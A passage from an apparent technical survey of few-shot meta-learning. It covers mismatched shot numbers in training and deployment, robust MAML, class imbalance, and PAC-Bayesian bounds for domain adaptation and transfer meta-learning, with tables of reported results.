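$$\Sigma_\mu-\rho\,\bar\Sigma_s,\qquad\rho=0.001,$$

which are directions in which the classes differ a lot relative to the penalty for noise. This takes no further training of the network. The table compares the remedies in one-shot tests, where mismatch costs the most.

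| Dataset and network | Trained on 1 shot | Trained on 10 shots | Trained on 1–10 shots | Trained on 5 shots, then transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, 4 layers | 48.89% | 39.99% | 49.36% | 50.22% |
| miniImageNet, 7 layers | 52.65% | 42.20% | 51.74% | 51.93% |
| tieredImageNet, 4 layers | 47.37% | 35.38% | 47.67% | 48.85% |
| tieredImageNet, 7 layers | 49.78% | 40.86% | 50.74% | 53.05% |

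In three of the four rows, a transformed network trained on five shots beats the matched one. Even when the four-layer miniImageNet network is trained on ten shots, the transformation raises its accuracy from 39.99% to 48.98%, almost the same as the matched network's. The transformation raises the matched network's accuracy only from 48.89% to 49.07%.

Most of the recovery comes from using fewer directions. Keeping the 60 directions with the largest total variance, without separating the two kinds of variance, raised the one-shot accuracy of the network trained on five shots from 44.75% to 48.72%. But a network with only 60 outputs from the start reached 44.77%, so the reduction has to come after training. Cao and colleagues chose the number of directions and $\rho$ using miniImageNet, so the results there may be inflated, but the same settings also worked on tieredImageNet.

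These results change what the grid implies about mismatch, because they show that an embedding trained with many shots still contained the information needed for one-shot tasks. A fixed linear transformation could recover that information, but the embedding had spread it over too many noisy directions, much as in the networks of Saunshi and colleagues that were scored on their own adaptation examples.

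### Adversarial training, where more shots help

The complexity of an embedding depends on more than the number of training shots, and other parts of training can change which number works best. Duan and colleagues studied this in systems designed to resist adversarial attacks, which are barely visible changes to an image that alter the prediction. Robust versions of MAML add the loss on attacked queries to the usual loss. The table shows their accuracy in 5-way 1-shot tests on miniImageNet with a four-layer network. FGSM is a one-step attack, and PGD is a stronger attack with several steps.

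| Method and training shots | Unaltered images | FGSM attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MAML, 1 shot | 45.00% | 3.71% | 0.60% |
| Robust MAML, 1 shot | 37.16% | 29.95% | 27.87% |
| Robust MAML, 2 shots | 41.68% | 31.74% | 28.12% |
| Robust MAML, 6 shots | 43.82% | 30.60% | 26.71% |

Training with one shot, the same number as in testing, gave the lowest accuracy on unaltered images. Training with six shots raised that accuracy by 6.7 points but lowered accuracy under the PGD attack by 1.2 points. With a deeper network, ResNet-12, the gain on unaltered images was only 2.3 points.

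Duan and colleagues attribute this to the number of directions in the embedding. With one training shot, the adversarial loss cut this number from 80 to 22, and training with six shots brought it back to 86. If about 80 directions suit a one-shot task, then extra shots help by restoring directions that the adversarial loss removed. This explanation fits the measurements, but they did not test it by changing the number of directions in some other way.

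The result seems to conflict with the argument that matched training minimizes the transfer risk. The robust objective also includes attacked images, so it need not give the lowest error on unaltered ones, which explains part of the conflict. It can't explain all of it, because two-shot training was also better under the FGSM attack, which Duan and colleagues used in training. The argument also depends on unlimited tasks and perfect optimization, whereas the experiment used 64 training classes and 12 epochs. The base learner took five gradient steps in training and ten in testing, so one-shot training did not reproduce the deployed learner exactly.

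### Different numbers of examples for each class

In real tasks, one class may have a single example while another has nine. *Few-Shot Learning with Class Imbalance* (Ochal, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2021) tested whether training on such tasks helps. Standard training used five images for each of five classes. Random-shot training drew between one and nine images for each class, exactly as the random-shot test did.

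Random-shot training improved performance on random-shot tasks for only five of the nine meta-learning methods, and it often lowered accuracy on balanced tasks. The table gives miniImageNet results for four of the methods. A relation network learns how to compare a query with a class, whereas a prototypical network compares them using a fixed distance.

| Method | Balanced test, standard training | Balanced test, random-shot training | Random-shot test, standard training | Random-shot test, random-shot training |
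|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 64.37% | 51.65% | 55.54% | 49.24% |
| Matching network | 62.27% | 59.58% | 57.26% | 54.79% |
| MAML | 61.83% | 50.79% | 50.83% | 43.14% |
| Relation network | 64.76% | 63.50% | 58.86% | 61.33% |

The variance calculation of Cao and colleagues helps explain why prototypical networks have trouble when classes have different numbers of examples. The expected squared distance from a query to the average of its own class's $k$ examples is $(1+\frac1k)\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c)$, which is $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c)$ for one example and $1.11\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c)$ for nine. The noise in the averages adds equally to every distance and cancels when all classes have the same number of examples, but otherwise it makes small classes look too far away. After standard training, in tasks whose classes had one, three, five, seven and nine examples, the prototypical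 network recognized 3% of the queries from the smallest class and 84% of those from the largest.

The mixed-shot networks of Cao and colleagues did not have this problem, because every class within a task had the same number of examples. The harm therefore seems to come from unequal numbers of examples within a task, not from varying the number between tasks. The studies also used different numbers of classes in training. When Ochal and colleagues trained a prototypical network on 20 classes at a time, random-shot training lowered its score by 6.0 points on balanced tests and raised it by 1.9 points on random-shot tests.

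Correcting the imbalance at deployment often worked better than training for it. Ochal and colleagues repeated images from the smaller classes, with small alterations, until all classes were the same size. After standard training, this raised the prototypical network's accuracy on random-shot tests from 55.54% to 59.08%, and MAML's from 50.83% to 58.15%. Combining random-shot training with some form of repetition gave at best 57.35% for the prototypical network and 54.09% for MAML. Training a few of the methods on five times as many random-shot tasks made no significant difference. Matching training exactly to deployment is evidently not enough if the base learner can't handle imbalanced tasks well.

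The number of classes can also affect accuracy more than the number of shots. For *Meta-Album* (2023), a collection of image datasets, researchers trained systems on five-class tasks and tested them on tasks with 2 to 20 classes and 1 to 20 images per class. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.55 with the number of classes and 0.1 with the number of shots. Tasks with more classes are harder for any system, though, so these correlations don't measure how much error comes from a mismatch between training and test tasks.

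### Full-data methods against subsampling methods

Ding and colleagues tested the two strategies their theorems cover. Reptile and PACOH adapt on all $m_i$ examples of a training task, while MAML and PACMAML adapt on a subset about as large as a deployment sample.

Their first experiment measured errors on the Sinusoid tasks for which they had computed the bounds, averaging over 40 models trained on eight different sets of tasks. As the number of examples per training task rose from 5 to 100, the errors of MAML and PACMAML kept falling, while those of Reptile and PACOH fell and then rose. An appendix describes PACOH's results only as levelling off earlier than PACMAML's, so the rise in PACOH's error may be small.

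For PACOH, the number of examples is the more likely cause of the rise. With a Gaussian process as the base learner, PACOH's objective is essentially the log-probability of each task's labels, so training amounts to predicting each label from the examples before it, as with the long records of Huang and Michailidis. When a task has 100 examples, only 6% of these predictions use five or fewer examples, so training mostly rewards good performance with larger samples. Reptile's curve is harder to interpret because Reptile is scored on the same examples it adapts on.

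The second experiment used 5-way 1-shot tasks from miniImageNet. MAML and PACMAML adapted on one image per class, while PACOH adapted on all $m_i$ images in the episode. Only the network's top layer adapted. BMAML, a Bayesian version of MAML, trains a predictor adapted on the small subset to resemble one adapted on more data. The accuracies have standard errors of about 0.9 points.

| Method | $m_i=10$ | $m_i=20$ | $m_i=40$ | $m_i=80$ |
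|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACOH | 31.2% | 37.0% | 41.6% | 44.6% |
| BMAML | 29.9% | 34.3% | 41.5% | 44.2% |
| MAML | 47.3% | 48.0% | 47.8% | 48.1% |
| PACMAML | 47.8% | 49.1% | 48.9% | 50.1% |

PACMAML outperforms PACOH at every $m_i$ tested, but the gap shrinks from 16.6 points to 5.5 as $m_i$ rises from 10 to 80. Over that range, PACOH goes from adapting on twice as many examples as are available at deployment to adapting on 16 times as many. If this mismatch were PACOH's main problem, the gap should have grown.

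The overfitting that Ding and colleagues suspect in PACOH's base learner is a better explanation. It leaves the lower layers little to learn from and is worst in small episodes, which would explain why PACOH improves as episodes grow. BMAML's results also suggest that a small adaptation set is not enough, since BMAML adapts a predictor on five examples, as in deployment, yet does about as badly as PACOH.

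In the third experiment, Ding and colleagues trained the language model BERT-base on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and tested it on 12 others, such as rating product reviews and classifying social-media posts. The table gives the average accuracy over the 12 tasks.

| Method | Examples per adaptation in training | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 32 | 48.21% | 53.52% | 57.38% |
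| BMAML | 64 | 47.27% | 52.08% | 56.53% |
| PACOH | 256 | 50.47% | 54.83% | 58.22% |
| PACMAML | 64 | 51.58% | 55.68% | 59.18% |

None of the methods was trained with exactly the number of examples used at deployment. The deployment tasks had between 2 and 13 classes, so four shots per class meant 8 to 52 examples, or 18 on average. MAML was trained with 32 examples, much closer to this than PACOH's 256, yet PACOH was 2.3 points more accurate. With 16 shots per class, or 73 examples on average, PACOH's lead was only 0.8 points. Its lead was thus largest where its training and deployment numbers differed most. Ding and colleagues suggest that MAML did poorly because it is sensitive to the learning rate.

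PACMAML's lead over PACOH is also uneven. At four shots, it comes entirely from three tasks, two on recognizing types of names and one on messages about disasters. On the other nine tasks, PACMAML trailed by an average of 0.3 points. PACMAML adapted one more layer of the model than PACOH did, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the adaptation set's size.

### Separating the number of examples from the scoring

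In Ding and colleagues' classification experiments, switching from PACOH to PACMAML changes both how many examples the base learner adapts on and whether it is scored on those same examples. Other studies come closer to separating these effects. Cao and colleagues, and Duan and colleagues, varied the number of shots and always scored on new images. Saunshi and colleagues, and Bai and colleagues, mainly varied whether the scoring examples were new. The table compares the effects on miniImageNet accuracy.

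| Change in training | What it varies | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network, 10 shots instead of 1, tested at 1 | Number | −8.9 |
| Prototypical network, 1 shot instead of 10, tested at 10 | Number | −3.6 |
| Robust MAML, 6 shots instead of 1, tested at 1 | Number | +6.7 |
| Saunshi and colleagues, scoring on the adaptation examples, tested at 5 | Mainly scoring | −31.9 |
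| Bai and colleagues, scoring on the adaptation examples, tested at 5 | Mainly scoring | +3.8 |
| PACOH instead of PACMAML, $m_i=10$, tested at 1 | Both | −16.6 |
| PACOH instead of PACMAML, $m_i=80$, tested at 1 | Both | −5.5 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of PACOH's deficit comes from the number of examples. With $m_i=10$, it adapts on two images per class. In the grid of Cao and colleagues, even training with five shots was only 4.1 points worse in one-shot tests. If the effect on PACOH is similar, most of its 16.6-point deficit must come from the scoring or from other differences between the algorithms. With $m_i=80$, it adapts on 16 images per class, and the number of examples alone could account for the 5.5-point deficit that remains.

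The clearest evidence that mismatch itself raises the error therefore comes from the grid for prototypical networks and the decline Duan and colleagues saw in plain MAML. Across both image datasets and both architectures in the grid, training with ten shots instead of one raised the error by 9 to 12 points when testing with one shot, while training with one shot instead of ten raised it by 2 to 5 points when testing with ten. A developer who expects one example per class has good reason not to train only on large support sets, but can avoid most of the added error by mixing the numbers of shots in training or by reducing the embedding's dimension afterwards.

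## When deployment tasks differ from training tasks

A developer can match the number of examples used in deployment and still train on the wrong tasks. Vinyals and colleagues trained their matching networks on one-shot episodes, yet accuracy was 34 percentage points lower on one-shot tasks about dogs than on tasks with randomly chosen new classes. That gap is about three to four times the accuracy that Cao and colleagues' networks lost on one-shot tests when trained with ten shots instead of one. Part of the gap arises because dogs are hard to tell apart.

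### How a shift interacts with a small sample

The one-number learner from earlier sections, which multiplies the average of a task's $k$ examples by a fixed number $c$, shows when each error dominates. Suppose that the means of the deployment tasks, still with variance 1, vary around $b$ instead of zero. The expected squared error becomes

$$(1-c)^2(1+b^2)+\frac{4c^2}{k}.$$

The factor $(1-c)^2$ reflects how strongly the learner relies on its prior, and the shift does harm in proportion to it.

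| Examples in training | Examples in deployment | No shift | $b=1$ | $b=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.44 | 3.36 |
| 25 | 1 | 2.99 | 3.01 | 3.07 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

With 25 deployment examples, the shift hardly matters because the data outweigh the prior. With one example, the matched learner depends mostly on its prior, and a shift of two standard deviations quadruples its error. Matched training is much better when the shift is small, but once $b$ exceeds about 1.9, the matched learner does worse than the learner trained with 25 examples, which gives the single example more weight. A developer who could relearn the center from deployment tasks would bring the one-example error back to 0.80 for any $b$.

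### The classical bound for domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is the usual framework for studying a change of distribution within a single problem. The learner has labelled examples from a source domain $D_s$ and must predict labels in a target domain $D_t$, for which it often has only unlabelled inputs. For example, a spam filter trained on one person's mail may have to work for someone who receives very different mail.

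The standard result is due to Ben-David and colleagues, and Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, restate it. For every classifier $h$ in a set $\mathcal H$,

$$L_t(h)\le L_s(h)+\sup_{h',h''\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_t(h'\ne h'')-\Pr_s(h'\ne h'')\Big|+\mu,\qquad \mu=\min_{h^*\in\mathcal H}\big(L_s(h^*)+L_t(h^*)\big).$$

Here $L_s$ and $L_t$ are the error rates in the two domains. The middle term is the largest change between the domains in how often two classifiers disagree, and $\mu$ is the lowest total error a single classifier can achieve across both domains.

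The proof uses the triangle inequality. Let $h^*$ be the classifier that attains $\mu$. If $h$ is wrong about a target input, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $L_t(h)\le L_t(h^*)+\Pr_t(h\ne h^*)$. The target disagreement exceeds the source disagreement by at most the supremum. In the source domain, the two classifiers can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so $\Pr_s(h\ne h^*)\le L_s(h)+L_s(h^*)$.

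Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the disagreement term, but $\mu$ depends on the target labels. Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certifying Whether to Adapt* why no method can detect a change in the labelling from inputs alone. If every source label is 0, two target domains can have the same inputs as the source while every label is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Unlabelled data can't distinguish the two domains, but a classifier that always answers 0 is perfect in the first and always wrong in the second.

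The supremum is also very conservative, because it covers pairs of classifiers that no learner would choose. Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners*, point out that the supremum is the same for a randomly initialized network as for a carefully trained one.

### Averaging over pairs of predictors

PAC-Bayesian theory can replace this worst case with an average. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2018), in *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers*, develop an approach that they first published in 2013. Draw two predictors $h$ and $h'$ independently from the posterior $Q$. Let $d_s(Q)$ and $d_t(Q)$ be the probabilities that they disagree on an input from the source and from the target. The domain disagreement is

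$$\mathrm{dis}(Q)=|d_t(Q)-d_s(Q)|.$$

It is never larger than the supremum in the classical bound, and it depends on the posterior that the learner actually uses.

The 2013 theorem bounds the target error by $L_s(Q)+\mathrm{dis}(Q)+\lambda(Q)$. Here $\lambda(Q)$ is the target error of the best target posterior $Q^*$, plus the rates at which $Q$ and $Q^*$ disagree in the source and in the target. The learner cannot estimate $\lambda(Q)$ without target labels. The bound is also poor when the two domains are identical, because the domain disagreement $\mathrm{dis}(Q)$ is then zero but $\lambda(Q)$ usually isn't.

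The later version avoids this. Let $e_s(Q)$ and $e_t(Q)$ be the joint errors, meaning the probabilities that both predictors are wrong. With two classes, the Gibbs error in either domain is

$$L(Q)=\tfrac12 d(Q)+e(Q),$$

because exactly one of two disagreeing predictors is wrong. Subtracting the source equation from the target equation gives

$$L_t(Q)\le L_s(Q)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{dis}(Q)+|e_t(Q)-e_s(Q)|.$$

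The last term still requires target labels, but it vanishes when the domains are the same.

If a posterior gives equal weight to two predictors, two independent draws from it pick different predictors half the time, so $d$ is half the share of inputs on which the predictors differ. The table compares two targets, each with a Gibbs error of 25%.

| | Source | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|---|
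| Both predictors right | 85% | 60% | 75% |
| Exactly one right | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Disagreement $d$ | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Joint error $e$ | 7.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| Gibbs error $L$ | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Half the domain disagreement | – | 5% | 2.5% |
| Change in joint error | – | 10% | 17.5% |
| Bound on the target error | – | 25% | 30% |

A developer can see without labels that the two predictors disagree three times as often in target A as in the source. In target B, the predictors agree on every input but are both wrong on a quarter of them. The unlabelled data look reassuring, but most of the bound comes from the term that nobody can estimate.

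Germain and colleagues derive an algorithm from this approach, PBDA, which minimizes the source error, the domain disagreement and the KL divergence. It leaves out the change in joint error, even though that change depends on the learned posterior.

### A density ratio in place of the hidden term

Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2016), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, bound the target's joint error by reweighting the source's:

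$$L_t(Q)\le\tfrac12 d_t(Q)+\beta_q\,e_s(Q)^{1-1/q}+\eta,\qquad \beta_q=\Big(\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D_s}\Big[\Big(\frac{D_t(x,y)}{D_s(x,y)}\Big)^q\Big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

The ratio measures how much more common a labelled example is in the target than in the source. As $q$ goes to infinity, $\beta_q$ approaches the largest such ratio, $\beta_\infty$, and the exponent approaches 1. The term $\eta$ covers target examples that never occur in the source. It is the probability of drawing such an example times the worst error any predictor makes on these examples.

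The proof splits the target's joint error into two parts. Where the source has data, the target's joint error equals the source's with each example weighted by the density ratio, and Hölder's inequality separates the weights from the errors. Where the source has no data, $\eta$ bounds the error by its worst case.

In the two-predictor example, suppose the ratio is constant within each of the first three rows. The largest ratio is 3 for target A and 5 for target B, so the density-ratio bound with $\beta_\infty$ is 30% for A and 37.5% for B. The disagreement bound, computed with the true change in joint error as in the table, is tighter, at 25% for A and 30% for B. Germain and colleagues say that the density-ratio bound is tighter except in a special case, but they first replace the true change with a density-ratio estimate of it.

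The density-ratio bound is more useful for training because neither $\beta_q$ nor $\eta$ depends on the posterior, so the algorithm doesn't have to ignore a quantity that changes with the posterior it chooses. Germain and colleagues' second algorithm, DALC, treats $\beta_\infty$ as a setting to tune. It allows some errors on source examples if this moves the decision boundary into a gap between clusters of target inputs.

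A version for finite samples uses the observed disagreement $\hat d_t$ on $m_t$ unlabelled target inputs and the observed joint error $\hat e_s$ on $m_s$ labelled source examples. For any $b,c>0$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_t(Q)\le\frac{c'}2\hat d_t(Q)+b'\,\hat e_s(Q)+\eta+\Big(\frac{c'}{m_t c}+\frac{b'}{m_s b}\Big)\Big(2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac2\delta\Big),$$

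where $c'=c/(1-e^{-c})$ and $b'=\beta_\infty\,b/(1-e^{-b})$. The divergence counts twice because the proof draws two predictors. With a largest ratio of 5, the learner needs five times as many source examples for the same precision. With only five target inputs, the formula adds at least 74 percentage points at 95% confidence, even if the divergence is zero.

Both of Germain and colleagues' approaches assume two classes. Sicilia and colleagues note that the formula $L=\frac12d+e$ fails with more than two. Given a fox, one predictor might answer "kettle" and the other "canoe", so they disagree and are both wrong. The proof of the disagreement bound then fails. The density-ratio bound is still valid, because $L\le\frac12d+e$ holds for any number of classes.

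Sicilia and colleagues prove a bound for many classes that goes back to the triangle inequality:

$$L_t(Q)\le\hat L_s(Q)+\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\,\hat d_h+\hat\mu+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}\delta}{2m}}.$$

Here $\hat d_h$ is the largest difference between the two samples in how often $h$ disagrees with another classifier, $\hat\mu$ is the lowest total error that a single classifier can reach on the two samples, and $m$ is the number of target examples. The formula follows from applying Maurer's bound to the target sample and the triangle inequality to the two samples. The source sample size does not appear under the root, and with five target examples the root is at least 0.67. Because the source and target samples are independent, $P$ can be learned from the source, and the divergence then measures only what the learner changes after seeing target inputs.

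### Shifts between environments

Comparing individual examples is of little use for few-shot tasks with new classes. If no training photograph shows a dog, the source domain has no data on dogs and $\eta$ can reach 100%. Yet few-shot learners often handle new classes well, because they carry over a way of learning from a support set. A bound for them therefore has to compare environments instead of individual examples.

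Jose, Simeone and Durisi (2020), in *Transfer Meta-Learning*, do this. Their training tasks come from one environment and their deployment tasks from another, with the same number of examples per task in both. Let $\tilde p(D)$ and $p(D)$ be the probabilities of task $D$ in training and in deployment. Their PAC-Bayesian bound has a within-task part much like Amit and Meir's. For losses between 0 and 1 and $n$ tasks from the training environment, the part for generalizing to new tasks is

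$$\sqrt{\frac1{2n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\frac{\tilde p(D_i)}{p(D_i)}+\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P)+\ln\frac2\delta\Big)}.$$

The sum of log-likelihood ratios grows in proportion to $n$, so dividing by $n$ does not remove it. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the expression approaches $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\|p)/2}$.

Suppose that 90% of the training tasks have dissimilar classes and 10% have similar ones, while deployment has equal shares of each. The divergence is 0.37, which adds 43 percentage points to the bound however many tasks the developer collects. If the learner errs on 10% of queries in tasks with dissimilar classes and 40% in tasks with similar ones, its actual error rises from 13% to 25%. A developer who knows the two shares can calculate the 25% by reweighting the training tasks, without adding the 43 points.

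If training includes a kind of task that never occurs in deployment, the ratio is infinite, even if practising on that task helps. Tasks that occur only in deployment don't make the penalty infinite. Germain and colleagues instead divide the target density by the source density, so their ratio can stay finite when the source has extra kinds of data, but not when it lacks kinds found in the target. Neither bound is informative in the dog experiment, because the training tasks contained no dogs and the deployment tasks contained only dogs.

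Jose and colleagues also bound the average gap, and there the divergence compares whole samples of $m$ examples instead of the tasks themselves. This divergence can never fall as $m$ grows, because larger samples make the environments easier to tell apart. In the one-number illustration with a shift of 1, it is

$$\frac{m}{2(m+4)},$$

which is 0.10 for one example and 0.43 for 25. The damage goes in the opposite direction. With matched training, the shift adds 0.64 to the squared error at one example and only 0.02 at 25. The bound measures how visible a shift is, which is a poor guide to how much it hurts a learner that can adapt.

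The log-likelihood ratios in the PAC-Bayesian bound do not depend on the hyper-posterior, so they drop out when Jose and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective. Ding and colleagues' penalty for unequal sample sizes drops out for the same reason. When tasks and examples are few, Jose and colleagues' algorithm can do better than minimizing the average training loss. The improvement comes from regularization, because the objective contains no measure of the shift between training and deployment tasks.

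A few tasks from the deployment environment can be more useful than any number from elsewhere. Jose and colleagues allow a mix of tasks from both environments, and the part of their bound shown above is smallest when every task has the same weight, however large the shift. In the example with easy and hard tasks, this part is still 43 points with 950 tasks from the training environment, 50 from the deployment environment and a hyper-posterior divergence of 10. If the developer instead learns the prior from the 950 tasks and tests it on the other 50, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between the observed error and the transfer risk to 17 points.

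### Which data reduce which error

The bounds differ in form but largely agree on what helps with each source of error.

| Source of error | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Source error known only from a sample | More labelled source examples |
| Disagreement known only from samples | More unlabelled inputs from both domains |
| A prior learned from few tasks | More independent tasks |
| Different numbers of examples per task | Matched training |
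| Different distributions of tasks | Training tasks more like those in deployment |
| A change in the labelling | Target labels |
| Target examples with no counterpart in the source | Data from the missing region |

More data of the kind the developer already has does not help with the last three rows. The support set of a few-shot task does provide target labels, but five labels can only partly correct a bad prior.

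The exchange rate between similar data and the task's own data is easy to calculate in the one-number illustration. It applies, for example, to a system that retrieves solved examples from another domain and puts them into a language model's prompt. Suppose the mean of the other domain differs from the task's mean by a random amount with variance $v$. The average of $r$ retrieved examples then has an expected squared error of

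$$\frac4r+v.$$

Retrieving more examples reduces only the first part. Together, the retrieved examples are never worth more than $4/v$ of the task's own examples, which is 16 for $v=0.25$ and one for $v=4$.

Retrieval can also increase error if the learner treats all examples alike, as the simple transformer of Li and colleagues does. Averaging nine of the task's own examples gives an error of 0.44. Adding 91 retrieved examples with $v=1$ and averaging all hundred raises it to 0.87. Giving the retrieved examples a suitably lower weight would instead reduce the error to about 0.31.

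### Do measures of similarity predict transfer?

Such measures can guide a developer only if they predict which transfers will succeed. Sicilia and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on five domain-adaptation datasets to study their bound and the approximations it needs. The bound includes $\mu$, the lowest total error a single classifier can achieve on both domains. The usual estimate of $\mu$ requires the classifier to do well on held-out data from both domains. They found that this requirement typically inflated the estimate, so they use the version for the samples at hand. That version still needs target labels, which a researcher may have but a developer facing a new domain usually lacks. Thousands of the models also share a dataset, so they provide fewer than 12,000 independent tests of a similarity measure.

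In *Unified Structural Factors for Transfer Learning Generalization with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, Gao (2026) claims that two measures have much stronger predictive power. Both use the embeddings of a network trained on the source task. The feature overlap rate is the share of the target embeddings' squared length that lies within the main directions of the source embeddings. To measure effective task complexity, Gao clusters the target embeddings and computes the entropy of the cluster sizes, which is highest when the clusters are equally large.

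Gao trained BERT on one language task from the GLUE collection and tested it on another without further training. According to the paper, the two measures together explain 83% of the variance in target error over six pairs of tasks, while standard distances between the distributions explain 11% or less. These distances include the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution's mass must move to produce the other, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average features.

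Six pairs are very few for a regression with two predictors. Two random predictors would explain 40% of the variance on average, and at least 83% about 7% of the time. Gao fitted the coefficients to these six pairs and did not test them on others. The study also leaves out three of the nine possible pairings of its three source and three target tasks.

The published regression results do not match the published data either. The table compares the reported share of explained variance with the share explained by a linear regression on the paper's data.

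| Predictor | Reported | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| MMD | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| Feature overlap | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Task complexity | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Feature overlap and task complexity | 0.83 | 0.97 |

Recalculation improves the figures for Gao's measures, but it improves those for the Wasserstein distance much more, so that the distance does almost as well as either measure. Feature overlap and task complexity have a correlation of −0.96 across the six pairs, so the data can't separate their effects. Which of the three target tasks a pair has accounts for 75% of the variance on its own. This may be partly because Gao measures error as one minus a correlation on one target, a similarity-rating task, and as classification error on the other two.

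Gao sets the number of clusters equal to the number of target labels. A two-label target therefore has two clusters, whose entropy is at most one bit, yet three of the four complexity values for two-label targets are above one.

The theorem meant to justify the measures also has a gap. Its proof replaces $\sqrt{1-F}$ with $1-F$, where $F$ is the feature overlap, and treats the result as an upper bound, but the square root is larger when $F$ is between 0 and 1. At the highest overlap in the study, 0.78, the square root is 0.47, while the proof uses 0.22. Gao also adds the complexity term by a heuristic argument, as the paper acknowledges. The measures may still be useful, but this study is weak evidence that they predict transfer better than older distances, and it doesn't test adaptation from a few target examples.

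### Certifying an update against the old model

A developer may only need to know whether an adapted model will do better than the existing one, not what its target error is. Ariq and colleagues bound the difference in target error, $L_t(Q)-L_t(h_0)$, between a candidate posterior $Q$ and a baseline $h_0$ fixed in advance. The developer deploys the candidate if the upper bound is below zero and otherwise keeps the baseline. Bounding the difference helps because inputs that are hard for both models cancel out.

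The radial certificate takes the difference in source error between a candidate and the baseline, then adds an MMD-based penalty for the size of the shift, so it can never approve a candidate that does worse than the baseline on the source. The directional certificate also takes into account which inputs have become more common.

A candidate can have higher error than the baseline on the source but lower error on the target. Suppose there are two kinds of input, and the candidate's error is 0.96 higher than the baseline's on the first and 0.96 lower on the second. If the first kind makes up 80% of the source and 20% of the target, the candidate's error is 0.576 higher on the source and 0.576 lower on the target. Ariq and colleagues tested a candidate with these differences, along with others, on synthetic data. Each run used 10,000 labelled source examples and 10,000 unlabelled inputs from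 each domain.

| Update | True change in target error | Radial certificate accepts | Directional certificate accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse on source, better on target | −0.576 | 0% | 100% |
| Harmful control | +0.576 | 0% | 0% |
| Eight kinds of input, strong shift | −0.800 | 0% | 100% |
| Eight kinds of input, weaker shift | −0.401 | 0% | 100% |
| Eight kinds of input, moderate shift | −0.098 | 0% | 0% |

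The directional certificate led to no harmful choices, but it did not certify the improvement of 0.098, for which its average bound was +0.038. The accepted updates also produced far larger gains than most updates do in practice.

On Covertype, a real dataset of forest types, the certificate rejected every update, so it performed the same as a rule that always kept the old model. This avoided harm under shifts between geographic areas, where adapting without a check raised the error by up to 2.75 percentage points in the planned tests. (An exploratory test with a larger set of candidates gave a figure of 5.66 points.) But the certificate also rejected some small improvements that a direct check with 10,000 target labels found.

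The bound was vacuous for neural networks on corrupted photographs. Ariq and colleagues say that this setting violates the theorem's assumptions, and they present the bound here only as a diagnostic.

A single few-shot task has too few inputs for these certificates to be useful. The MMD can be at most 2. With 10,000 inputs from each domain, the allowance for sampling error in the MMD is about 0.08, but with five target inputs it is 1.8. To use the certificates, a developer would have to pool inputs from many deployment tasks and make one decision for all of them.

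Target labels are most useful where the two models disagree, since the labels of other inputs cannot affect the comparison. In one test, the models disagreed in a region containing 1% of the target inputs. Ariq and colleagues screened about 200,000 unlabelled inputs to find 2,000 from that region and had only those labelled, which reduced the average uncertainty about each kind of input from 0.581 to 0.032.

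## Whether the bounds are tight enough to guide training

A bound of 62% on a true error of 10% is of no use to a hospital that needs proof that a classifier works. A developer could still use the bound as a training objective if priors with a lower bound also tend to have a lower error.

### One task or the average over tasks

Most of the bounds so far limit the transfer risk, which is an average over tasks and can hide bad failures. If the transfer risk is 10%, up to a fifth of the tasks can have an error of 50% or more. A certificate for a single task covers the predictor that the user gets, but it must rely on that task's few examples. At 95% confidence, about 50 of 1,000 deployed predictors might exceed their certified error limits. Making all 1,000 certificates hold at once adds $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.9, to the numerator of each bound, which loosens the bound only slightly with 2,000 examples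 but a great deal with five.

A developer can also bound the share of tasks on which a system performs well. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives such a bound for systems that learn by trial and error, accounting for the limited number of tasks and of trials in each. The idea suits few-shot classification, because a developer with 600 photographs per class can adapt the model on one photograph per class and measure its error on the rest almost exactly. If the model reaches the required accuracy on all of 59 independent tasks, the developer can be 95% confident that it will do so on at least 95% of future tasks.

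### Certificates and training objectives

Several common shortcuts make a bound invalid as a certificate but leave it useful as a training objective. The simplest is to drop constants like the penalty $\Delta_\lambda$ of Ding and colleagues, which do not affect the choice of prior. Without them, the computed value may be lower than the true error. In one version of the PACOH bound of Rothfuss and colleagues, the omitted constant is at least 0.25. The terms that do depend on the prior need the right weights, as Amit and Meir showed by comparing two valid bounds as training objectives.

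Another shortcut concerns the temperature, which controls how closely the posterior follows the sample. In Catoni's bound, a number $b>0$ plays this role, with larger values giving the sample more influence. If the developer fixes $b$ in advance, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every posterior satisfies

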